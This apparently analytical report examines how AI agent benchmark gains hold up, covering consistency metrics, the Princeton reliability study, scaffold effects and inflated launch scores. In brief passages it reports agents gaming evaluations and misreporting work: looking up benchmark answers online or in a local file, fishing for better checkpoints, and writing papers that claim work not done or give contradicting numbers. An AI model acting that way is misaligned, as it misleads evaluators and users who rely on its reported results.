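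The improvement on tool errors is better evidence of general robustness, because the model was not trained on them. It made no further tool call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 after ordinary training. It tried again more often, but not always correctly, and wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

However, ordinary training had made the model worse at handling tool errors, lowering its accuracy from 37.1% to 32.3%. About half of the 9-point advantage of perturbed training therefore just makes up for that loss. Perturbed training raised accuracy by 4 points over the original model.

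Training on perturbed examples didn't always improve accuracy, even on the kinds of perturbation those examples included. With confusing extra tools, for instance, accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary training.

The experiment covers one small model and single-request tasks, so it doesn't show whether the method would help leading agents on long tasks. A harder test would be to train a web agent on pop-ups, distorted layouts and failed clicks, then check whether it could work out StressWeb's double-click rule without having practised on it.

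## Consistency across repeated runs

An agent's result can change between two runs of the same task, but most benchmarks run each task only once. A single run per task can't distinguish agent A, which always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, from agent B, which has a 60% chance of solving each one.

### Passing once and passing every time

Two measures separate these agents. Let p be an agent's chance of passing a task in one run, and assume that the runs are independent. The agent fails all k runs with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of passing at least once is

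pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its chance of passing every time is

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average over all its tasks.

| | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, always the same 60 tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B, 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Averaging A's success rate across tasks before raising it to the fifth power would also give 8%, which is wrong because A never fails the tasks it can do. If an agent's average success rate is a, its pass^k can range from a^k, when every task has the same chance of success, to a, when it solves the same tasks on every run.

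Measuring pass^k takes at least k runs per task. If an agent passes four of five runs, its estimated pass^2 is 60%, because both runs passed in six of the ten possible pairs. Squaring the 0.8 pass rate instead gives 64%, and estimates made this way are slightly too high on average.

pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with reliable tests. pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts. The creators of τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, for simulated customer service. An airline that handles the same request for many customers needs the agent to get it right each time. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

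### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University carried out the broadest study of these questions. In *New Paper*, their post introducing the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the AI industry lacked even a good definition of reliability. The study's final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

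The researchers tested each model on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and the 26 sound tasks in the airline section of τ-bench. The GAIA questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the grader accepts only answers that match the reference. Each model ran every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Outcomes still varied because of rounding differences and changing server load. Agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these results suggest.

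The researchers then altered the tasks in three ways. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A program made tool calls fail, with the fault probability set to 20%. Another program changed the format of data and tool names, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

From these runs they measured four dimensions of reliability.

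- **Consistency** here covers the sequence of actions and the time and money spent, as well as the outcome of repeated runs.
- **Robustness** is how much of its success rate the agent keeps under the three disturbances.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are. A language model judged this from the transcripts.

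The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic mistake.

For consistency of outcomes, the formula is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of runs that the agent passed. A task scores 1 if all five runs passed or all five failed, 0.36 if one run differed from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. For each disturbance, robustness is the retention ratio, capped at 1:

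robustness = min(disturbed success rate ÷ normal success rate, 1)

Four readers found an error in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the faulty formula gave zero to every task on which the agent's outcome varied between runs. The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which the agent got the same outcome every time.

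In an uncorrected version of Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the least consistent agent scored 0.31 for consistency, meaning it got the same result in all five runs on 8 of the 26 tasks. Its success rate was 65.4%, but it passed at most 8 tasks (31%) in all five runs.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an open-ended web search can go wrong in more ways.

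Averaged over both benchmarks, the dashboard's success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while its reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. These scales aren't directly comparable, because even the least reliable agent scores 0.69, which leaves little room for a dramatic rise. Compared with that agent, the most reliable one (0.87, with a success rate of 74.6%) is 58% closer to perfect reliability and 70% closer to perfect accuracy. By this measure reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than it appears to on a chart of the raw scores.

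Outcome consistency was modest for every model. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Rewording the instructions lowered agents' success rates more than tool faults or changed formats did. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the 15 agents kept an average of 82% of their success rate with reworded instructions, compared with 97% with tool faults and 98% with changed formats. Results under rewording ranged from 66% to 100%.

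Some of the loss from rewording may come from paraphrases that changed how hard the task was. In one example from the paper, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands becomes a question about the population of Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. Other paraphrases could have made tasks harder, for instance by dropping a detail about the format of the answer. The researchers filtered out very short paraphrases but don't report having people check the rest.

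The effect of rewording probably depends on the task too. In AgentRobustBench, where each task is a single request, rewording and typing errors lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that in GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and go further astray with each step.

The researchers also report better calibration, meaning that agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. Part of this gain follows from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its success rate, so it looks better calibrated as it gets more answers right. Google's models fit this pattern on τ-bench. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, the success rate rose from 59.0% to 80.8% from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, and the calibration score rose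 from 0.60 to 0.81.

Other gains seem more genuine. GPT-5.5 has a calibration score of 0.89 on τ-bench with a success rate of 79.5%, so it can't be claiming certainty every time.

A user also needs to know which answers to doubt. The study measures how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, using the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right far more often than 2.5 Flash, but it scored lower on this measure, at 0.57 compared with 0.77.

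Two kinds of fault in the GAIA tests could have distorted the measurements of consistency as well as accuracy. Before the final version, the researchers found that agents could reach the answers through a file in their directory or through copies of GAIA online. They also found that agents failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because software was missing. An agent that looks up the answer passes every time, and one that can't open the file fails every time, so both faults would make agents look more consistent. They fixed the faults and reran the tests.

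### How often current agents pass every time

The dashboard doesn't list pass^k, but readers can estimate it from the τ-bench figures. Those figures are consistent with three runs per task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% corresponds to 62 passes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3 runs), while no whole number of passes in 130 runs (26 × 5) gives 79.5%.

A task's three runs either all agree, which scores 1, or split two to one, which scores 1/9. The outcome consistency score therefore gives the number of tasks whose runs all agreed, and the success rate narrows down how many of those were passes. The table applies this to the Google figures and to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last three columns count tasks out of 26.

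| Model | Success rate | Same outcome every time | Passed every time | Passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 20 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 21 | 18–19 | 23–24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 18 | 10–12 | 18–20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 16 | 12–15 | 22–25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 20 | 18–19 | 24–25 |

The three newer models each succeed in about 80% of runs but pass every run on only about 70% of the tasks. That share would probably be lower over five or more runs.

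In all three pairs, the share of tasks passed every time rose at least as much as the success rate. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, for example, that share rose by 19 to 27 points, while the success rate rose by 19. A company that needs the same request to succeed every time therefore gained at least as much as the success rates suggest. These figures are imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks, but they give no sign that success rates rose without agents becoming more reliable.

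This is compatible with the Princeton conclusion, because pass^k rises when an agent becomes either more capable or more consistent, whereas Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure consistency separately from capability.

### Separating consistency from accuracy

An agent can have high outcome consistency even if it usually fails. One that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. On GAIA, an agent with a success rate of 12.9% has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which succeeds 79.2% of the time.

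An agent's consistency score can fall when the agent improves. If an agent that always failed a difficult task starts to pass it 60% of the time, its true outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. The user is still better off, at least if failures do no harm.

A small number of runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. If the agent's true chance of success is p, the share of successes in five runs varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/5. The formula doubles the share and squares the result, so the expected score is

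(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5

The second term is the bias. When p is 50%, the true consistency is 0 but the expected score is 0.20, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Agent B, with a 60% chance of success on every task, has a true consistency of 0.04 and an expected score of 0.23. With three runs instead of five, the divisor is 3 and B's expected score rises to 0.36.

If C is the published score and K the number of runs, the corrected score is

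(K × C − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

The correction lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench from 0.83 to 0.74. It doesn't change the order of agents that had the same number of runs, but without it, a comparison between an agent with three runs and one with five would favour the agent with three. Princeton's formula is defensible as a description of the runs that took place, which is how the dashboard presents it, but readers are more likely to want to know how the agent will behave next time.

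To see whether agents became more consistent apart from becoming more accurate, one can calculate the correlation between two runs of the same task. If C is outcome consistency and a is the success rate, it is

(C − (2a − 1)²) ÷ (1 − (2a − 1)²)

The correlation is 1 for Agent A, whose first result on a task always predicts its second, and 0 for Agent B, whose first result predicts nothing about the second beyond the overall 60%. For an agent that always fails, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is appropriate because its results give no evidence either way.

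| Older → newer model | Benchmark | Outcome consistency | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.72 → 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.65 |
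| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.74 |

The small number of runs also makes these correlations somewhat too high, but it affects both models in a pair in the same way if they had the same number of runs. On GAIA, all three pairs improved by only 0.03 to 0.04, although their success rates rose by 24 to 33 points. The τ-bench changes are mixed and are based on few tasks. These results support the Princeton finding. Most of the rise in Google's outcome consistency comes from higher accuracy, and the underlying tendency to repeat the same result has hardly changed.

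The overall reliability score also counts taking different routes to the same answer as unreliable. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro for repeating actions in the same order (0.61 compared with 0.71), even though its outcomes were more consistent. A bank that has to audit each step may care about this, but someone who only wants a correct answer probably won't. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users can leave this measure out of the overall score.

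A weak agent can get a perfect robustness score because it has few successes to lose. One agent answers only 34.4% of GAIA questions correctly but scores 1.00 for all three kinds of robustness. Capping scores at 1 also biases them slightly downward, because it removes chance gains and keeps chance losses. On 26 tasks, chance alone can produce a visible loss. GPT-5.5's score of 0.92 for robustness to changed formats on τ-bench reflects a 6-point drop in success rate, which is fewer than two tasks.

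### Whether capable agents need separate reliability tests

Some people object that separate reliability tests are unnecessary because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and a confidence estimate of 100% would be accurate for it.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but reply that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, two agents with the same success rate can differ as A and B do, and A's failures are easier to debug because they stay the same. An agent can also do well on the original instructions and badly on reworded ones.

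An agent with an 80% success rate, about the best on the dashboard, could have a pass^5 (the share of tasks it passes five times in a row) anywhere from 33% to 80%. At 97.7%, the best human-graded score on Online-Mind2Web, the range is only 89% to 97.7%. Repeated runs therefore add less information on benchmarks that agents have nearly solved, although a remaining failure could still be serious. They matter most on the harder benchmarks that developers now use instead.

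A second objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. The researchers respond that users should choose and weight the measures according to the job.

### Why tool faults did so little harm

In the Princeton study, most agents' scores barely fell when tools failed. In AgentRobustBench, tool errors lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average, and in AgentNoiseBench, disturbed tools lowered scores on τ²-bench by 22 points. The results probably differ mainly because the Princeton agents encountered far fewer faults than the 20% setting suggests.

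In Rabanser and colleagues' published procedure, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault. The software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent receives anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. The agent therefore receives a fault in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105), and has only a 19% chance of encountering one in a run with ten tool calls. AgentRobustBench, by contrast, blocks the first call in every task.

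If a visible fault lowers an agent's chance of success by 30 points, as in AgentRobustBench, but only 19% of runs contain one, the average loss is about 6 points. An agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time would keep 93% of its score, which isn't far from the 97% average on GAIA. By this rough calculation, the frequency of faults alone could explain most of the difference.

The kind of fault also differed. In the Princeton study, 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections. These are easy to detect, and the agent can usually succeed by calling the tool again. The other 10% returned partial, malformed or empty data. None of the faults returned a believable but false answer. AgentNoiseBench did include false and misleading responses, which are harder to notice and which a retry may not correct. It also searched for disturbances that hurt an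 agent, while the Princeton study fixed its disturbances in advance.

The format changes were similarly mild. Renamed fields still had recognisable names, and the software translated the agent's commands back before carrying them out. Nothing the agent needed was missing or wrong. In AgentPerturb, by contrast, agents had to cope with deleted information and false instructions, and in StressWeb's most damaging test the buttons worked differently. The Princeton team also designed a more severe level, which shortens names such as "basic_economy" to "Y", but used the medium one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in practice and leave out, for example, redesigned databases and new versions of software interfaces.

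The models may also explain some of the gap, since AgentRobustBench tested mostly small ones. But GPT-5.2, a leading developer's model, kept only 62% of its GAIA score when tools failed. Faults would cause a loss that large if the agent made about 22 tool calls per question and every visible fault ruined the run. The same model lost nothing on τ-bench, so the cause may instead be how it worked with the GAIA scaffold. Rerunning the model on GAIA with the faults switched off would show whether they caused the loss.

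## How much of a reported gain survives a fair comparison

When a company announces that its new agent scores 20 points higher than the last one, the two scores often come from tests run under different conditions. The new agent may run on a better model, but it may also have a better scaffold, more computing time or more attempts at each task. The task set or the grader may have changed, and the new score may be more inflated than the old one. A fair comparison changes one of these things at a time.

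### Taking apart a 20-point gain

Suppose an agent scored 54% on a 500-task benchmark last year, and its successor now scores 74%. In each row of the table for this invented example, one more condition is the same for both agents.

| What is equal | Older agent | Newer agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (scores as announced) | 54% | 74% | 20 points |
| Tasks | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| Tasks and attempts | 60% | 69% | 9 points |
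| Tasks, attempts and scaffold | 63% | 69% | 6 points |
| All of these, without unearned passes | 62% | 66% | 4 points |

Before testing the newer agent, the company dropped 50 tasks it considered broken. The older agent had passed 270 of the original 500 tasks but none of those 50, so it scores 60% on the remaining 450. The newer agent also had two attempts at each task, and with one attempt it scores 69%. Moving the older model into the newer scaffold raises its score to 63%. An audit of the transcripts finds unearned passes on 1% of tasks for the older model and 3% for the newer one.

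The remaining 4-point gain has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so this comparison doesn't establish that the newer model is better.

Some of the other 16 points are also real improvements for users. The better scaffold adds 3 points for anyone who uses the product, and the second attempt adds 5 for a user who can pay for it and tell which attempt worked. A buyer could reasonably count 12 points of improvement, while a researcher comparing models would count 4. The remaining 8 points, 6 from dropping tasks and 2 from unearned passes, are not improvements.

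How the gain is split between model and scaffold also depends on which one changes first. Suppose the newer model scores 64% in the older scaffold, before the audit. Changing the model first then adds 4 points and the scaffold 5, while changing the scaffold first adds 3 points and the model 6. Both splits are correct. They differ because the new scaffold adds 5 points to the new model's score but only 3 to the old model's. An evaluator has to run both models in both scaffolds to detect this difference.

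### Common scaffolds, costs and transcripts

Few published results allow such a comparison. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, selected nine models and nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They could find earlier results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold for only two of the benchmarks, so they ran the agents themselves, 21,730 times, at a cost of about $40,000.

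For Online-Mind2Web they used two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. The table gives success rates in percent from Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 |

The newer Claude generation scores 8 points higher than the older one with SeeAct, but less than 2 points higher with Browser Use. GPT-5 beats Claude Sonnet 4 by 6 points in one scaffold and trails it by 8 in the other. Each agent ran only once, and these differences have margins of error of nearly 8 points, so their exact sizes are uncertain. But a developer could report quite different gains from the same models by choosing the scaffold.

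Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser Use cost $1,577, about nine times the $171 for GPT-5 with SeeAct, although their scores were about 2 points apart. In October 2026 the leaderboard's maintainers disclosed that their software had counted some responses twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of some agents but not others. Depending on which of these two agents the error affected, the true cost ratio could be as low as about 5 or as high as about 18.

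Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Scaffolds built for one benchmark beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but those gains may not carry over to other work.

The researchers also used a language model to search transcripts for behaviour that success rates don't show. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, the agent in the official repository had real test tasks among its worked examples, so the researchers discarded its results. Other problems lowered scores. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

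The leaderboard is less useful for judging progress in 2026, because its maintainers have stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues for reporting cost alongside accuracy. The researchers re-tested three elaborate programming agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. The agents debugged their code, explored alternatives or reflected on their mistakes. The researchers compared them with a much simpler method, which calls the model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passes the example tests. None of the three agents was significantly more accurate than the simpler method, but two cost over 50% more and the third cost over 50 times more.

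Retrying can greatly raise an agent's score when tests can identify a correct attempt. If an agent has a 40% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds 64% of the time with two attempts and 78% with three, a 38-point gain with no change in the agent. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should control for cost even if they only want to know which design is best.

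### Coding agents in one simple scaffold

In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran current models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the same simple scaffold and system prompt for each. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the top ten models scored between 70.0% and 76.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 75.6%. The 1.2-point difference is well within its margin of error of about 5 points, so the newer model showed no measurable gain on this test.

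Most of the rise over a longer period survives. Developers' best scores on this benchmark had gone from 40% to more than 80% in a year, and a model in a plain scaffold still reached 76.8%. Elaborate scaffolds account for only a few points of the increase, unless the older models would also have done better in the plain one. The rerun doesn't correct for memorised solutions or faulty tests, the problems that led OpenAI to stop using the benchmark that same month.

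Several later studies varied the scaffold and kept the model fixed.

- Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
- Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared the developer's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. The developer's scaffold was 1.25 points worse for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points better for GPT-5.5.
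- Researchers at Shandong University ran five models in three scaffolds on nearly 500 tasks, as reported by Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*. The most elaborate scaffold and the simplest one had equivalent success rates to within 5 points, though the third did worse. Costs differed by up to three times.

The Shandong team also found that changing the scaffold altered the result on the 45 hardest tasks a median of 13% of the time, the same as rerunning an unchanged agent. Arjmandi's averages are less conclusive, since the margin for Opus 4.8 ranges from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better. Opposite effects may also cancel out in those averages. The developer's scaffold trailed by 9 points on repository tasks and led by 24 on programming contests, although Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data.

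Scaffolds therefore seem to matter less for coding in 2026 than they did for web browsing in 2025. This may be because a coding agent needs little more than a terminal, while web scaffolds differ in how they present a page to the model. Stronger models may also need less help from a scaffold. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines an experiment in which the financial software company Ramp moved models from their developers' scaffolds to a generic one. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points, while the much stronger Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. But GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, even though the two have almost the same rating on the general index micjm uses.

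Even with the same model and scaffold, hardware and time limits can change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computing resources alone can change results by more than the few points that separate leading models. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a correct repair.

### Launch-day scores

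Companies rarely publish enough detail to rule out such effects. In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta released models within a week, and each announcement included a score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE: 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores aren't a reliable ranking because, as *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) showed, they didn't come from one experiment. The companies tested their own models and took many of their competitors' scores from public leaderboards or from one another's announcements.

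Reusing a published score is reasonable if the conditions match. But Marie warns that the new model may get the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, while its competitors keep older scores from weaker set-ups. That makes the newest model look better in each announcement.

Two companies can report very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's announcement gives Claude Opus 5 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%, while Meta's gives them 50.3% and 46.7%. Treating Anthropic's Opus 5 score as a baseline for Meta's would show a 23-point gain, even though the model hadn't changed. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, so the order of the two models was more stable than their scores.

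Opus 5's reported score on OSWorld 2.0 also varies by source. It is 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 68.3% in Meta's, and 44.3% in a list of benchmark results on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. The 44.3% figure counts only fully completed tasks, while the other two presumably include partial credit.

### Whether progress is an illusion

Scores have risen, and audits have confirmed that many of them are inflated. But most of the progress is illusory only if the inflation has grown enough to explain most of the rise.

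Some gains shrink under equal conditions or on new tasks. Opus 4.6 does no better than Opus 4.5 when both run in the common scaffold. Three newer models beat their predecessors by less on new search questions than on BrowseComp. METR's comparison with software maintainers also suggests that the trend is somewhat inflated.

Scores often fall sharply when a harder benchmark replaces an old one. The table gives scores in percent from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Cognition sells coding agents and makes the SWE models.

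| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5 | 7.6 | 42.0 | |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 | 44.2 | 17.7 |
| SWE-2 | 92.8 | 27.3 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 37.3 | 47.5 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 54.6 | 45.5 |

SWE-2 has the best score in the table on the older Terminal-Bench but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score on the newer one. That is a good reason to distrust the old ranking, but it doesn't show that the old scores were inflated, because harder tasks would lower scores even if the old ones were accurate.

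We can test for trend inflation by comparing gains on the old and new versions of Terminal-Bench. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by 1 point on the old version and 21 on the new one. From SWE-1.7 to SWE-2, it rose by 11 points on the old and 20 on the new. The newer models' leads grew on the new version because the old one had little room left at the top. Their leads should have shrunk if they were mainly better at exploiting the old test. The OpenAI comparison is less certain. Sol's 37.3% matches a figure in Anthropic's announcement, so Sol and Astra may have run in different scaffolds.

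SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with further training by Cognition, so comparing the two is a particularly clean way to measure the effect of that training. SWE-2 leads by 4.5 to 6.2 points on all four tests, with its largest lead on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition published after releasing SWE-2. So the benefit of the training did not shrink on new tasks.

FrontierCode was also designed to make lenient grading harder. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for software they maintain and defined what they would accept. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, even if the rest works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. In version 2.0, the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the tasks have 43% more essential requirements. Because both the tasks and the grading changed,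 the fall in scores can't be attributed to either alone.

Cognition has an interest in the results, but its own model fell from third to sixth among the eight models the company tested on both versions. The two leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, kept at least 80% of their scores, while Kimi K3 kept 40%.

Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks graded by programs against hidden references, allows models to be compared within the same scaffold. On the 122 tasks of version 1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. In Moonshot's scaffold, Kimi K3 completed 35.2% and Kimi 3.1 Pro completed 43.4%. Each gain has a margin of error of about 12 points, which the OpenAI gain barely exceeds and the Moonshot gain does not. With partial credit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.1%, a gain that is harder to attribute to chance.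 MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed the same share of tasks, 29.5%, in Codex and in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Comparing the benchmark's early and later scores could also suggest a false trend. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in June, reports an average full pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier. By late 2026, the leaderboard's top score was 45.9%. The difference isn't a 45-point gain in a few months, because the two figures cover different sets of tasks, and the first is an average and the second is a maximum.

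New benchmarks show that newer models still lead, but they don't show how much of the rise in scores on the old benchmark came from real improvement.

Direct corrections sometimes change reported results only slightly. Removing the known leaks lowered Anthropic's BrowseComp scores by less than 1 point, and most of the rise on Online-Mind2Web remained under careful human grading.

Some results can be checked without a benchmark's grader. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of some of the proofs. These versions are in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step and rejects any proof with a gap. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. But where the problem was open, neither a memorised published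 solution nor a lenient grader can explain the result.

These proofs show that the ability exists, but they don't show how often an attempt succeeds, and they provide little evidence about office work. In a broader but less strict test, UC Berkeley researchers took 48 published computer-science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and gave an agent five hours per paper, without internet access, to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code for 28 of the papers, according to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

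The claim that most of the progress is illusory therefore fails, because it requires inflation to have grown enough to account for most of the rise in scores. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that some benchmarks exaggerate some gains.

### Tasks with checkable answers and tasks without

More careful critics accept that the gains are real but question how far they extend. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. Benchmarks mostly contain easily verified tasks because a program can grade them.

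Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality and the other about detecting faults in a type of neural network. For each, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

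The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it.

An outside expert argues that a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of these problems, in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of Nature's report. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and seen nearly all the same failures. The fault is therefore unlikely to lie in one particular scaffold, though a better one might still help. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

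*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine leading agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, using unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

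*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the published method's improvement after accounting for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement and reran nearly identical experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

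This last result complicates the distinction, because the agents failed to find a new idea even though a program could measure the improvement exactly. In the Lean proofs, by contrast, a model did find something new that a program could check. OpenAI's figures for its own agents don't fit a simple division either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference (running trained models). Programming is usually among the easier kinds of work to check.

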